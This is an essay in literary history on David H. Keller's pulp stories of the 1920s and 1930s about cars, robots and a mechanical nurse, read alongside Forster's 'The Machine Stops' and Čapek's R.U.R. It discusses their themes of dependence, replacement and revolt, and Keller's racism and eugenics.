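# David H. Keller and early fiction about machines overpowering humanity

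## Forster, Čapek and the magazines Keller wrote for

David Henry Keller (1880–1966) was an American psychiatrist who wrote science fiction, fantasy and horror for the pulps, inexpensive fiction magazines printed on wood-pulp paper. These magazines were the main outlet for American science fiction from 1926 into the 1940s. Several of Keller's stories from the late 1920s and early 1930s warn against machines such as cars, robots and automatic factories. Two European works had already shown machines or artificial workers bringing humanity down: E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (written in 1920), the source of the word "robot".

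### Keller and Gernsback's magazines

Keller was born in Philadelphia and studied medicine at the University of Pennsylvania. He struggled for about ten years as a horse-and-buggy doctor, then took a junior post at Anna State Hospital in Illinois in 1915 and worked in psychiatry from then on. These details come from Fantastic Writers and the Great War's *David H. Keller*, a biographical page that relies largely on the science fiction historian Sam Moskowitz, who wrote about Keller in 1947. During the First World War Keller treated soldiers for shell shock, the term then used for mental breakdown in combat. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Keller, David H, M D* speculates that this experience, rare among American science fiction writers, may help explain his gloom about civilisation. In an unpublished autobiography that Moskowitz read, Keller himself dwelt on his hospital years and the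 "sheer terror" he found in disturbed minds.

Keller had written since boyhood, mostly for himself, and Moskowitz saw two shelves of unpublished novels and stories in Keller's house. His first published science fiction story, "The Revolt of the Pedestrians", appeared in *Amazing Stories* in February 1928, when he was 47. Seven more followed in the same publisher's magazines that year, and by 1935 he had published at least fifty. He kept up his medical work throughout because fiction alone did not support his family. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests he may have been drawing on old manuscripts, so a story's publication date may be a poor guide to when he wrote it.

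The publisher Hugo Gernsback, who had made his name with magazines about radio and popular technology, launched *Amazing Stories* in April 1926. It was the first English-language magazine to publish only science fiction. In his opening editorial, he asked for stories like those of Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Edgar Allan Poe, which mixed romance with scientific fact and prophecy, and promised that readers would learn some science painlessly. He lost control of *Amazing* in 1929 and started *Science Wonder Stories* and *Air Wonder Stories*, which he soon merged into *Wonder Stories*. Keller wrote for the new magazines and kept selling stories to *Amazing*. In the 1930s, Gernsback also hired him to edit *Sexology*, a magazine about sex.

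Gernsback saw fiction partly as advance publicity for invention. Keller gave him stories about inventions that led to bad ends. This suited both men, since Keller typically introduced one new device and worried about what people would do with it, and Gernsback, who wanted prophecy, could print that as readily as praise for progress. Moskowitz, quoted in Fantastic Writers and the Great War, contrasted Keller with colleagues who wrote of rocket ships and ray guns, saying that he wrote "only of ordinary people" and the problems they might meet in a more specialised world. That description fits Keller's stories about machines, but he also wrote a novel about termites under a central intelligence and another about a race of underground dwarfs who conquer part of America. Keller was deeply conservative, racist and hostile to feminism, and he disliked many kinds of change besides the mechanical.

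### "The Machine Stops"

Forster wrote *The Machine Stops* (1909) as a reply to the optimism of Wells, whose *A Modern Utopia* (1905) describes an efficient world run by benevolent technical experts who keep a record of every citizen. Forster imagines that such a world has succeeded and examines the people living in it.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people live underground, one to a room. Vashti, a lecturer, sits in an armchair in a hexagonal cell. She is about five feet tall, toothless and hairless, with a face as white as a fungus. Buttons bring her food, clothes, music, literature and hot or cold baths. She talks to her several thousand friends through a glowing plate and gives ten-minute lectures to people who listen from their own armchairs. All beds are the same size, because a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. People do not touch one another, and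 Vashti is outraged when an air-ship attendant puts out a hand to steady her.

People are physically weak partly because of official policy. The authorities destroy infants who seem likely to grow too strong, and a Central Committee refuses Vashti's son Kuno permission to become a father. Kuno, who has trained his muscles by walking up and down a railway platform, finds a ventilation shaft left over from the city's construction and climbs it to the grass of Wessex in southern England. The Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, closes the hole he made in the tunnel and sends up long white worms, which drag him back down along with the ferns, the brushwood and everything else movable in the hollow. The Committee threatens him with "Homelessness", which means exposure on the surface, where the air is supposed to kill. Kuno tells his mother that he saw a woman living up there, and she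 decides that he is mad.

Over the following years, the abolition of respirators ends visits to the surface, and people who lecture about the sea find that they can compile their lectures from other lectures. Then religion returns. People pray to the Book of the Machine, its instruction manual, or to the lifts, or to the plates through which they see one another. In theory the Machine is still a human tool, but Forster writes that people serve it every year with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Its designers are dead, and each of their successors has mastered only one portion of the directions they left, so nobody understands the whole Machine any longer.

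The collapse starts with small defects. Gasping noises spoil the recorded music, the artificial fruit goes mouldy, the bath water stinks, and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain to one committee, which refers them to another, and after a while they get used to each defect. But they cannot tolerate the next failure, when beds stop appearing all over the world. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the public, touched by its frankness, agrees to wait. Light and air deteriorate. Then the communication system stops without warning, and the silence alone kills thousands who have never lived without the Machine's hum. Vashti and her son Kuno find each other in the dark among the dying and touch before a falling air-ship breaks the city open. Vashti predicts that "some fool will start the Machine again", but Kuno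 dies believing that people on the surface will carry on and that humanity has learnt its lesson.

It is hard to say who holds power in Forster's story. Kuno blames the Machine, saying that it has slipped out of human control, that it compels worship, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die." The worms give him some support, since they hunt him down and, by his account, kill the woman who came to help him. But they also collect the brushwood, which looks more like a repair routine than malice. The narrator instead blames humanity for over-reaching itself "in its desire for comfort". The Central Committee announces the new laws but does not originate them; it gives way to pressure from nobody in particular. The Machine never states an aim, gains nothing from the disaster and perishes in it. On the whole, the text favours the narrator's reading over Kuno's, since human beings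 have given up power but nothing with a mind of its own has clearly taken it.

### *R.U.R.*

Čapek's artificial workers do have minds, and in the end they want power. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), in the English stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, is named after the company that makes these organic robots in a factory on a remote island. The company's general manager, Domin, explains their history to a visitor. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovered a substance that behaves like living matter and tried to make a man from it, to prove that God was unnecessary. His creature took ten years to produce and lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, saw a business opportunity. He removed whatever a worker does not need in order to work, including happiness and piano playing, and kept strength, memory and intelligence. The factory now mixes paste in troughs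 for a thousand robots at a time, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves on a mill.

The managers say a robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It runs on three-quarters of a cent an hour, does the work of two and a half men and wears out in about twenty years. They say manufacturers who do not buy robots will go under. Alquist, the company's builder, points out that every worker in the world will lose his job. Domin agrees, and promises that within ten years goods will be almost free and people will live only to perfect themselves. He means it, and still defends the idea on what he believes is the last day of civilisation.

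The visitor, Helena Glory, has come on behalf of a Humanity League to free the robots, but she marries Domin instead. Humans cause the first of the troubles that develop over the next ten years. American workmen smash robots, and people arm other robots against the workmen. Governments then buy robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that one robot army has killed more than 700,000 citizens, evidently on its commander's orders. Human births have stopped. Dr Gall, who runs the company's experiments, says that people have become superfluous and that nature seems almost to have taken offence. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and factories keep ordering robots.

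Then the robots organise. In a leaflet, they declare man an outlaw and order all robots to kill every man and woman, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work. Gall confesses to the besieged managers that three years earlier he secretly altered the robots' "irritability". Helena had asked him to give them souls, hoping that robots a little more like people would not hate humans. One of the altered robots, Radius, has already told her, "I want to be master over people."

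The characters disagree about whether Gall's change caused the uprising. Gall thinks it explains everything. Busman, the business manager, calculates that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million, so the change hardly matters. He blames the sheer number of robots, and ultimately the customers, because "It's the demand that controls the output." There is evidence for both views. Long before the change, some robots would suddenly throw down their work and gnash their teeth. The company treated this as a fault and ground them up, but Helena thought it was a kind of revolt. Yet Radius, who leads the attack, is one of the robots Gall altered. The will to revolt probably comes from the altered robots, but mass production and the governments that taught robots to shoot make the uprising possible.

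The managers have one thing left to bargain with, old Rossum's manuscript, without which nobody can make a robot. They vote to trade it for their lives, then find that Helena burned it that morning, in despair because people had stopped having children. Busman takes half a billion in banknotes and cheques out to the robots and dies on the electric fence his colleagues have wired. The robots storm the house. They spare Alquist because he works with his hands, as they do.

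A year later the robots rule the earth. They have dug a billion tons of coal and keep nine million spindles turning for future generations, but they can neither breed nor manufacture more robots, so those generations will never come. Eight million robots have died in the year. When Alquist asks why they killed everyone, Radius tells him to read history and says that being human requires slaughter and domination. Alquist cannot recover the formula for making robots. He then meets two young robots, Primus and a second Helena, who each offer to die in the other's place, and he sends them out with the words "Adam—Eve." The play ends there, with Alquist the only human left alive and some hope for the robots.

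Čapek drew the idea of robots from work rather than from machinery. His brother Josef suggested the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning statute labour, the unpaid work that peasants owed by law. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* takes this as a sign that Čapek meant the play as a comment on slavery, class, race and social revolution. The text supports that reading, at least on class. Robots are what remains of a worker when an employer keeps only the useful parts, their leaflet reads like a parody of a revolutionary manifesto, and they despise managers who "only give orders", as strikers would. The war matters too. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, describes Čapek as appalled by its mechanical and chemical slaughter, and quotes his remark to the London *Saturday Review* that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands".

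Čapek did not want audiences to focus on the robots. Replying to critics in the same paper, he wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", a remark reproduced on Seton Hill University's page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In a later column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, which the journal *Science Fiction Studies* printed in English in 1996, he complained that people now pictured robots with metal limbs and insides of wire and cogwheels. By 1929 "robot" commonly meant a machine, often one in human form, and the pulp writers adopted the word in that sense.

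### Dependence, revolt and replacement

Forster's "The Machine Stops" is the plainest early case of *dependence*, the danger that people rely on machines so fully that they weaken, and die if the machines stop, even if nobody attacks them. Čapek's *R.U.R.* is the model for *revolt*, the danger that machines or artificial workers act on aims of their own and turn on people. Switching everything off would save Čapek's besieged managers but suffocate Forster's lecturers. *R.U.R.* also ends in machine takeover, if the term covers organic workers whom their makers class as machines, because the robots govern for a time. "The Machine Stops" does not clearly end that way.

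A third danger is *replacement*, in which machines take over people's work, play or care of one another at the wish of those who own or buy them. It runs through Čapek's play before any robot rebels. Manufacturers use robots because they are cheap, and the world's workmen lose their jobs. Gall says it is simply "more convenient" to have robots do the work, and he thinks a crowd would stone anyone who proposed to stop making them. At this stage the company and its customers hold the power, and the robots have no aims of their own. Each customer's purchase is sensible, but together the purchases make human beings unnecessary. Forster touches on replacement too, in the public nurseries that take over children at birth and the apparatus that drops from the ceiling to nurse Vashti when she feels ill.

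Dependence, replacement and revolt can overlap, as they do in *R.U.R.*, where the robots built to replace workers become the army that revolts. But they call for different remedies. A safeguard against rebellious robots would not help people who have forgotten how to walk, or a workman whose employer prefers an obedient machine. Keller's stories about cars are mainly about dependence, and his stories about robots are mainly about replacement.

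### Whether Keller knew either work

Americans could have seen or read *R.U.R.* well before Keller first appeared in *Amazing Stories*. The Theatre Guild opened the play at the Garrick Theatre in New York on 9 October 1922, according to *Producer's Note* (2022), which Blackbird reprinted from the Guild's 1923 edition. The note describes an immediate and enthusiastic welcome, though a producer had reason to describe it that way. Doubleday, Page and Company published the English text in 1923.

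Forster's story was much harder to find. It first appeared in the British *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909, and Sidgwick & Jackson of London collected it in *The Eternal Moment and Other Stories* in 1928. Keller's "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" was in print by February 1928, so the collection is very unlikely to have influenced that story, but it came out early enough to have influenced his robot stories of 1929.

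These dates show only that Keller could have encountered either work. Neither the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction nor Fantastic Writers and the Great War mentions Forster or Čapek when discussing Keller, and no source found shows him reading, seeing or discussing either work. He knew Čapek's word "robot", since he published a story called "The Threat of the Robot" in 1929, but by then anyone could have picked it up from a newspaper. This evidence doesn't support a claim that either work influenced him.

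## Keller's stories about cars

Road traffic killed around 200,000 people in the United States in the 1920s, and pedestrians were by far the largest group. Keller's "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" (*Amazing Stories*, February 1928, p. 1048) imagines a country that has made such killing legal and then official policy. The editors presented the story as a serious forecast. In a note printed with it, they wrote that pedestrians in large cities had already practically lost their rights, and they advised anyone who doubted that too much riding in cars was harmful to ask a doctor.

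### "The Revolt of the Pedestrians"

A woman walking from Ohio to Arkansas with her small son falls asleep on her feet. She wakes just in time to push the boy into the gutter before a chauffeur driving at sixty miles an hour runs her over. The lady in the back of the car complains about the jolt, then praises the chauffeur to her daughter because the jolt was so slight. The girl, who turns eight that day, has withered legs and has never tried to walk, which makes her mother proud. When she asks whether pedestrians feel pain, her mother says of course not, and ranks them "perhaps higher than apes, but much lower than automobilists", Keller's word for people who live in cars. The boy drags his mother's body to the roadside, stays with it until morning, and shakes his fist from the top of a hill.

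Keller then explains how people lost the use of their legs. Machinery gradually replaced muscle. Aeroplanes filled the sky, but most people stayed on the ground because the balance organs of their inner ears could not cope with flying. The "Successors of Ford" perfected a small car for use indoors, the autocar, and ramps replaced stairs. People left these "metal bodies" only to sleep. Golfers played and children rolled hoops from them. Over many generations, people's unused legs shrank, and ideas of female beauty changed to match.

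Legislators first reserved certain roads for cars, then banned pedestrians from the roads and denied them any legal remedy if a car hit them. Later laws made walking on a highway a felony and finally let drivers kill anyone they found there. When a national law closed every highway to them, pedestrians fought back with nails, glass, barbed wire and boulders, and Ozark backwoodsmen shot out tyres, but they were too few to be more than a nuisance. Senator Glass of New York then proposed the Pedestrian Extermination Act, which required state police to kill all pedestrians wherever they found them. About ten thousand were left in the United States. Glass called them degenerates and announced with pride that a car had just killed the last one in his constituency, a man of over ninety who was trying to visit his wife's grave. Only the senators from Kentucky, Tennessee and Arkansas opposed the Act.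 The government offered a bounty for each pedestrian killed, a silver star for each county that killed all its pedestrians and a gold star for each state that did so. The Act had been in force for a year when the boy saw his mother die.

The oppressors are people with votes, police and a theory of progress. Their cars have no will of their own and go where people steer them. Power among the automobilists also belongs to a few. A century after the Act, everyone has an income, a concrete house with concrete furniture, four paper suits a year and food in bricks stamped with the number of calories. Keller calls this socialism, but the rich still choose the government. The most powerful of them, William Henry Heisler, has an estate on the Hudson behind thirty miles of iron fence, and his family reputedly owns the President and the judges of the Supreme Court.

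### The colony and the switch

By this time, just over two hundred pedestrians survive in a colony in the Ozark Mountains. Automobilists believe that pedestrians are extinct, and a museum in Philadelphia displays a family of them in a glass case. The boy from the opening scene grew up to lead the colony, and his great-grandson, Abraham Miller, is now its hereditary president. The colonists farm, hunt and run laboratories. They train some children as spies, who travel through automobilist country by car with their legs tied up. Keller writes that the colonists want liberty and not revenge, though he has just described Miller as prepared by three generations "for the ultimate revenge".

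Heisler keeps it secret that his daughter Margaretta walks. As a baby she screamed when she first saw a car, and attempts to put her in one gave her convulsions that nearly killed her. An old professor interested in genealogy traces the trait to a Heisler woman who married one of the Millers a hundred years before and boasted that she had never ridden in a car. He uses pictures in old books to teach the girl to skip and bounce a ball. By seventeen she shoots ducks with a bow and reads by candlelight. Heisler half envies her, and admits that he and his kind are "dependent on a machine for every part of our daily life". He remarks that candles would be useful if the electricity failed, but that it never does.

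One June afternoon Miller brings twelve leaders of industry, including Heisler, to the hundredth floor of a New York office building. Each descends from a senator who voted for the Extermination Act. Miller asks them to let his people come back and walk where they please in safety. He asks them because they, not the voters, decide who governs. One man asks for a week to find out what the public thinks, but Heisler insists on an immediate answer. Another points out that there are two hundred million automobilists and two hundred pedestrians. He wants to leave the colony in its valley and arrest Miller. The rest are just as hostile, except Heisler, who says he no longer cares about anything.

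Miller speaks the colony's motto, "We will come back", and electricians in the Ozarks, who have been listening by radio, throw a switch. His device stops electricity, steam engines and explosions, so petrol engines die and a pistol aimed at Miller only clicks. Accounts of the story often mention only the loss of electricity. Muscles, bows, watch springs and water mills still work. Heisler asks Miller to start everything again, but he cannot, because the device needed electricity and there is none left.

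Twenty million New Yorkers are sitting in cars or autocars at that moment. On the first day most of them stay where they are and cry with fright. On the second, with the water pumps dead and no food arriving, they begin to drag themselves out of the city by their arms, the fastest at less than a mile an hour. A dozen streets lead to each bridge, but each bridge is only as wide as one street. By noon the crowds on the bridges can no longer move. More people crawl over them and get stuck, then a third layer does the same, and those at the edges start falling into the river. Bodies fill the restaurants almost to the ceiling, with the food out of reach underneath. People bite one another before they die. A few nurses stay with their patients and feed them until they all starve.

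Miller walks out through this, praying and carrying a club, to fetch Heisler's daughter. At the end of the second day he meets her on the road, leading three horses, with the professor asleep on one of them. The two young people are soon too absorbed in each other to notice anything else. A hundred years later, New York is a museum. A boy sees a family of automobilists on display there, and his father gives him the talk that the law requires every pedestrian father to give.

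### Forster and Wells

The Machine in Forster's "The Machine Stops" breaks down by itself, while Keller's machines work perfectly until human enemies stop them, all in the same second. Keller's case against dependence is therefore narrower than Forster's. Forster's people die of dependence itself, since they can look after neither themselves nor the Machine. Dependence makes Keller's automobilists easy to kill, but they might have gone on for centuries, discontented and half poisoned by exhaust fumes, if Miller had left them alone.

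Worlds Without End's *Reading the Pulps #4*, a column on old magazine fiction, suggests that Keller may have taken his central idea from H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895). In that novel, a traveller to the remote future finds humanity divided into the childlike Eloi, who live idly above ground, and the Morlocks, who tend machines below it and eat the Eloi. Keller could easily have known Wells's work, because Gernsback reprinted much of it, including a ghost story in the same issue as "The Revolt of the Pedestrians". Both works also depict humanity split into two groups, one of them ruined by comfort.

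The details match less well. Wells's two species descend from the leisured and the labouring classes, and the Eloi still live off the Morlocks' work. Keller's pedestrians do no work for the automobilists, who would not notice if the pedestrians vanished. Keller's humans also have not fully split into two species, since a child with sound legs can still be born to a family that has used wheels for generations. Wells is a plausible source for the general idea, but the only evidence is the resemblance.

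### Mass killing and eugenics

Miller tells Heisler that the pedestrians acted in self-protection. The danger was real, because the Extermination Act was still law and the businessmen had just shown that they opposed repealing it. But the automobilists had believed the colony extinct until Miller announced its existence, and almost all of the people he kills had never heard of him. His stated reason for coming out of hiding was that the valley could not support a growing population.

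Keller makes Miller suffer for it. As the noise rises from the street, Miller paces the office and remembers a mouse he found as a boy, nearly torn in two by a barn door. It bit him when he tried to help, so he broke its neck, then vomited. He says the pedestrians were justified, but that it makes him sick. On the road he keeps away from towns because he longs to share his food with the dying but must save it for Margaretta. Still, nobody in the story argues that he was wrong. Heisler, whose world has just ended, calls it "a wonderful experiment". He agrees to write a history that will justify the pedestrians and to spend twenty years lecturing their young people as the last automobilist.

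Eugenics, the attempt to improve human stock by controlling who has children, appears on both sides. The automobilists followed the theory of a man named Bryant that 2 per cent of the population commits all crime. They segregated and sterilised those people, and crime ended. Keller presents this as a success, apart from one dry remark that it delighted everyone "not directly affected". Miller says that in the Ozarks a child occasionally grows up "abnormal—degenerate", and that such children "disappear". He lists this for the businessmen among the colony's merits, along with its diet and the age at which its girls marry.

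Miller uses the same word for these children that Senator Glass uses for pedestrians. Keller clearly means the senator's speech to horrify readers, but he gives no sign that Miller's remark should. In the story, he objects more plainly to the choice of victims than to extermination itself. Worlds Without End notes that some American states had adopted eugenics by then, and guesses that the magazine's readers took such ideas for granted.

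### A warning or a reactionary fantasy

*Amazing Histories, February 1928*, a retrospective on the website that now carries the Amazing Stories name, treats the story as satire in the manner of Jonathan Swift. It points to the society's reliance on vehicles, its polluted air and its comfort without happiness, and compares the hunting of pedestrians with the persecution of Native Americans. The early pages support this reading. Keller describes "a quiet Sunday in the country" as lines of cars racing at sixty miles an hour between walls of advertisements, with each driver trying to pass the next and none looking at anything. His sequence of traffic laws is also shrewd, because each takes only a little more from walkers than the one before, until the last allows murder. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts the story among the relatively few before about 1970 to treat car culture as a dystopia.

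Worlds Without End calls the same story a revolt against modernity and its hero a mass murderer. The column puts the dead in the billions, while the story gives a figure of two hundred million automobilists, but the charge does not depend on the number. It interprets the story's two kinds of humans as the liberals and conservatives of Keller's day. In this interpretation, a socialist, urban, scientific society has to die so that self-reliant country people can inherit the land.

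The nastiest evidence for this reading is a subplot about Miller's stenographer, a male spy disguised as a woman. A legless typist from the floor below, who thinks he is a woman, falls in love with him, and he with her. Keller calls both attachments pathological. After the shutdown, the spy tells her the truth and offers to take her to the country and look after her. She finds his muscular legs monstrous, bites through his neck and later starves. This has nothing to do with cars, but it fits a story in which Keller sets out to clear away everything he finds unnatural.

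The reactionary reading explains more of the text. Someone who detested cities, state provision and new sexual manners could easily have written the satire on motoring too. Reading the story only as a warning about dependence would not explain the typist or the vanished children. Keller does give that warning, though, and repeats it near the end, when Miller tells Heisler to teach the young what happened when the world "ceased to work, to sweat".

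### "The Living Machine"

Keller's other important car story, "The Living Machine," imagines a machine that gives people back their freedom to move, at least for a while. It appeared in Gernsback's *Wonder Stories* in May 1935. An inventor builds a car that drives itself and obeys spoken instructions. It needs no outside operator, unlike the driverless cars that were a familiar spectacle by then, which a person in a following vehicle steered by radio. In *Where to Next?*, a look back at the exhibition on autonomous vehicles he curated for the Computer History Museum, Weber (2019) calls it the first story about self-driving cars that the museum could find. However, the German writer Werner Illing had already put self-steering cars in his 1930 novel *Utopolis*.

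The driverless car reduces accidents. Old people cross the continent in their own cars, blind people can travel safely, and parents find it safer to send children to school in a driverless car than with a chauffeur. Young couples like it because it leaves their hands free. Weber observes that a present-day self-driving car company could use most of this as marketing. Seven years earlier, Keller had written about cars ruining the human body, but in this story they help people whose age or disability would otherwise keep them at home.

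Then a mechanic notices that the cars have come to life. They run along the highways without control, "chasing pedestrians, killing little children, smashing fences". Some crash on purpose to kill their own passengers. According to Weber, traces of cocaine in the gasoline have driven the cars insane.

At first the cars go where their passengers tell them, but once they go mad, nobody controls them. They turn on people, which brings the story closer to a machine revolt than "The Revolt of the Pedestrians", where only people rebel. The cars must have some kind of mind if cocaine can madden them, as the title implies, but Keller, a psychiatrist, attributes their violence to illness rather than to the ambition that drives Čapek's robots in *R.U.R.*

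### *The Metal Doom*

Between these two stories Keller published *The Metal Doom*, serialised in *Amazing Stories* from May to July 1932. All metal begins to rust, which ends advanced civilisation. The danger is again dependence, this time on the metal people use to make their machines, and the machines are destroyed too. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups it with the many Keller stories that start strongly but become inconsequential.

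## Keller's stories about robots that replace people

Keller's robots cause harm because they are good at the work their owners bought them to do, unlike his driverless cars, which go mad. In "The Psychophonic Nurse" (*Amazing Stories*, November 1928), a machine takes over caring for a baby in Kansas. In "The Threat of the Robot" (*Science Wonder Stories*, June 1929), machines have taken over American football and are moving into other jobs.

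### "The Psychophonic Nurse"

Keller opens with a married couple arguing about their three-week-old daughter. Susanna Teeple writes for the *Business Woman's Advisor* and could earn a thousand dollars a month if she had the time. The baby takes exactly seven hours of her day, spread over 110 interruptions. She cannot find a nurse, because women who need money already have other jobs. She has tried the electrical baby machines on the market. One clogged with talcum powder, and another, meant to remove regurgitated milk, nearly pulled the baby's ear off.

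Susanna's husband, Teeple, who runs a factory, goes to New York and commissions a nurse from the Eastinghouse Electric Company, an obvious play on Westinghouse. It is a padded figure full of springs, levers and radio tubes, and a long cord connects it to the house current. Each sound it recognises sets off one fixed series of movements. Teeple has had the orders numbered to keep this simple. At "one" the machine takes a bottle from a row, puts the teat in the baby's mouth and returns the empty bottle ten minutes later. "Seven" means a change of nappy and "twelve" a bath. The nurse cannot search for anything, so Susanna must put the baby, the bottles and the clean linen in exactly the right places by six each morning.

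A phonograph with a clock attachment calls out the numbers for the next twenty-four hours, following a baby doctor's timetable. Teeple has also allowed for needs outside the timetable. When a nappy gets wet, a fine copper wire inside it sends a current to an amplifier, which makes a sound, and the nurse changes the baby. If the baby cries, the machine picks her up and rocks her. Teeple says the machine has no intelligence and that the early months of child care need none.

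The scheme goes wrong when the baby starts to talk. By the time Susanna telephones the factory, the nurse has changed the child twenty-seven times since morning, though many of the nappies were dry. Susanna says the baby has nephritis, a kidney disease she has just read about. Teeple stays at home the next day and finds the cause. The baby has heard the phonograph say "seven" so often that she now makes a very similar sound, which triggers a change. The wire in the nappy can also start a change, but the machine doesn't use it to check whether one is needed. Teeple laughs and stops the unnecessary changes by removing the machine's response to "seven", though Keller doesn't explain how the timetable works without it.

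This episode is the cleverest thing in the story. The machine does exactly what its maker built it to do and still does the wrong thing. Once the child can roll over, she learns that she gets care only when she is lying in the middle of the crib, so she goes back there to wait.

Teeple, meanwhile, has begun disconnecting the nurse at night. He looks after the baby in the dark, kisses her when she is asleep and teaches her words. When Susanna notices how tired he is and suspects another woman, he does not correct her, since their marriage contract allows affairs. He then orders a second machine, Jim Henry, to push the pram along a straight country lane and back. It is made to look like him and wears his old blue serge suit. Each evening he waits in a clump of willows, disconnects Jim Henry and takes its place.

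In November a blizzard brings down the power and telephone lines while the baby is out in her pram. Susanna, who thinks her daughter is alone with a machine, prays for the first time in years. The next morning a party of Freemasons digs the baby, the robot and the baby's sick father, Teeple, out of a snowdrift. Teeple had wrapped his daughter in his coat, and she stayed fairly warm between him and the padded machine. He catches pneumonia and in his delirium tells Susanna everything. She gives up her writing and dismisses the servant and the nurse. Teeple later finds her in the kitchen, beating eggs for a cake.

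Teeple holds the power in this household. He pays for the nurse, sets its schedule and cuts off its current when he wants the baby to himself. He also owns the patents. Susanna's illustrated account in a New York newspaper brings Eastinghouse many orders, but the company can only file them, because Teeple says he wants to study the nurse further before he sells the rights.

### The factory that never stops

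News of the nurse sets off a public argument that extends beyond child care. Henry Cecil, who has replaced Wells as the leading science fiction author, writes a series of articles about a world where such machines do all the work. Henry Cecil was also one of Keller's own pen names, according to Google Play's page *David H Keller*, so the forecast is probably partly a private joke.

Cecil begins with a one-hour working day, in which a mechanic oils and adjusts a dozen automatons, gives them enough material for twenty-four hours, turns on the current and goes home. Cecil then removes the mechanic. If a machine can work, he argues, another can supervise it, and others can bring the raw material and carry away the finished goods. The factory would run day and night, seven days a week, without sickness or strikes, and clergymen respond by demanding a six-day week for the machines.

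A London society magazine goes further and proposes mechanical lovers. A man could leave his at the theatre cloakroom with his top hat, and trade her in when he tired of her. The United States bans the issue as immoral, which makes millions of people want to read it. Keller writes that most of the public find mechanical workers natural enough, because electricity has washed their dishes and polished their floors for years.

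Cecil promises that a society freed from paying for labour could supply luxuries to everyone. He doesn't explain why the factory owners would share their output or how people without wages would buy any of it, and nobody in the story asks him.

He does remark that men in the big assembly plants have largely become machines already. Keller had just taken that idea to an extreme in "Stenographer's Hands", in which a company still uses human workers but breeds them over generations to be typists. Author Wars' *Stenographer's Hands* lists the story in the Fall 1928 issue of *Amazing Stories Quarterly*.

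### Mothers, Watson and the "Black Mammy"

Keller aims most of the satire at Susanna. She cannot spare a Sunday to watch her supposedly sick child because she must finish a book called *Perfect Harmony Between Parent and Child*. When the baby cries in her arms, she decides not to interfere with the routine. Her husband enjoys looking after the baby and does it well, yet nobody suggests he do it openly while she keeps writing. Keller treats the end of her career as a cure. *Hugo's Robots*, a survey of robot stories in Gernsback's magazines, says the story is less about robots than about Keller's dated attitudes to women and work. That is true of the plot, but the "seven" episode and Cecil's factory would make sense without those attitudes.

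Keller also targets John B. Watson, a founder of behaviourist psychology, whose *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* came out in 1928. Susanna concludes from the book that children do better without mother love. She writes to Watson, who replies in a letter Keller invented that "a mechanical nurse was better than an untrained mother" and asks her for a chapter for his second edition. Susanna also worries that her husband's kisses will give the girl an Oedipus complex, an idea from psychoanalysis, which was a rival school to Watson's. Keller, a psychiatrist, presumably knew the difference but thought both schools made parents afraid of ordinary affection.

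The nurse is a racist caricature. Teeple has the machine made to look like a fat black woman, and the family calls it "Black Mammy". He says he had a black Mammy as a child and wants his daughter to have one too. He also boasts that the machine does not eat, is on duty all day and night, and draws no salary. Keller presents this as a homely touch and directs none of his satire at it.

Others described real machines in similar terms. In 1927 the science editor of the *New York Times* praised Westinghouse's Televox, an early remote-controlled machine, for obeying "without the usual human arguing, impudence or procrastination". The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, argues that Westinghouse tied its robots to white myths about slavery. The company later built a black robot called Rastus. Black Gate's *Telelux and Rastus* disputes some scholars' interpretations of that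 machine. Keller's nurse is less open to dispute because Teeple gives his reason for its appearance.

### "The Threat of the Robot"

Seven months later Keller returned to the questions Cecil had left out. Amazing Stories' *Wonder Histories, June 1929* quotes "The Threat of the Robot" at length. In the story, Ed Ball, a former football player, comes back to New York after twenty years of exploring and goes to a university match, where he sees robots thrash the human players.

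Hardly anyone goes to the stadium any more. Before television, crowds of a hundred thousand arrived by car and had nowhere to park, and many sat so far from the field that they needed binoculars. Now people watch at home and pay for each programme. The theatre industry bought the television patents before the invention could ruin it.

An engineer named Drach explains how robots came to play the game. His first one could bend over, snap the ball back between its legs and charge the opposing line. He stood nearby and shouted signals that each triggered one movement, much as the numbers do in "The Psychophonic Nurse". He gave it a fighting face, and it became a favourite with the team. Radio later allowed more elaborate control. Human players grew reluctant to face the machines, but the television audience didn't much mind which players were human.

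Another robot directs traffic. When a car crosses the beam of light shining into the robot's electric eye, the robot's arms change the signals to let that car through. The signals change again only after the beam has been unbroken for thirty seconds. Amazing Stories compares this to computerised traffic lights, and the comparison is fair because the machine responds to the cars instead of following a fixed timetable. Ball is also offered a female robot that can dance, smoke and talk slang, but he turns it down.

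Ball tells Drach that humanity loses something when machines replace men. Drach replies that bodies may suffer but minds are expanding, and adds that "the pedestrian as a race is doomed".

Ball then has a nightmare about where this leads. Robots sell subway tickets, dig ditches, put up skyscrapers and serve in the army and navy. Some, connected to typewriters and adding machines, keep the accounts in large offices. People lose their pleasures, then their comforts and finally the necessities of life. Unemployed men march to demand the right to earn a living, while robots in blue coats keep order with batons. One robot hits a poor woman on the head. Ball catches her falling baby in one hand and punches the robot with the other, and a dozen machines beat him unconscious.

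Keller published this story several months before the stock market crash of October 1929, when mass unemployment was not yet the major public issue it became in the 1930s. The dream adds the people who have lost their wages to Cecil's argument about cheap production, and shows how owners could use the same machines to control them. The robot police have no quarrel with the marchers, who address their demands to "capital". *Hugo's Robots* makes the same distinction, describing the robots as unintelligent and the threat as social. The companies that own the robots and the television patents hold the power, helped by an audience that prefers to stay at home.

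### Televox or Eric

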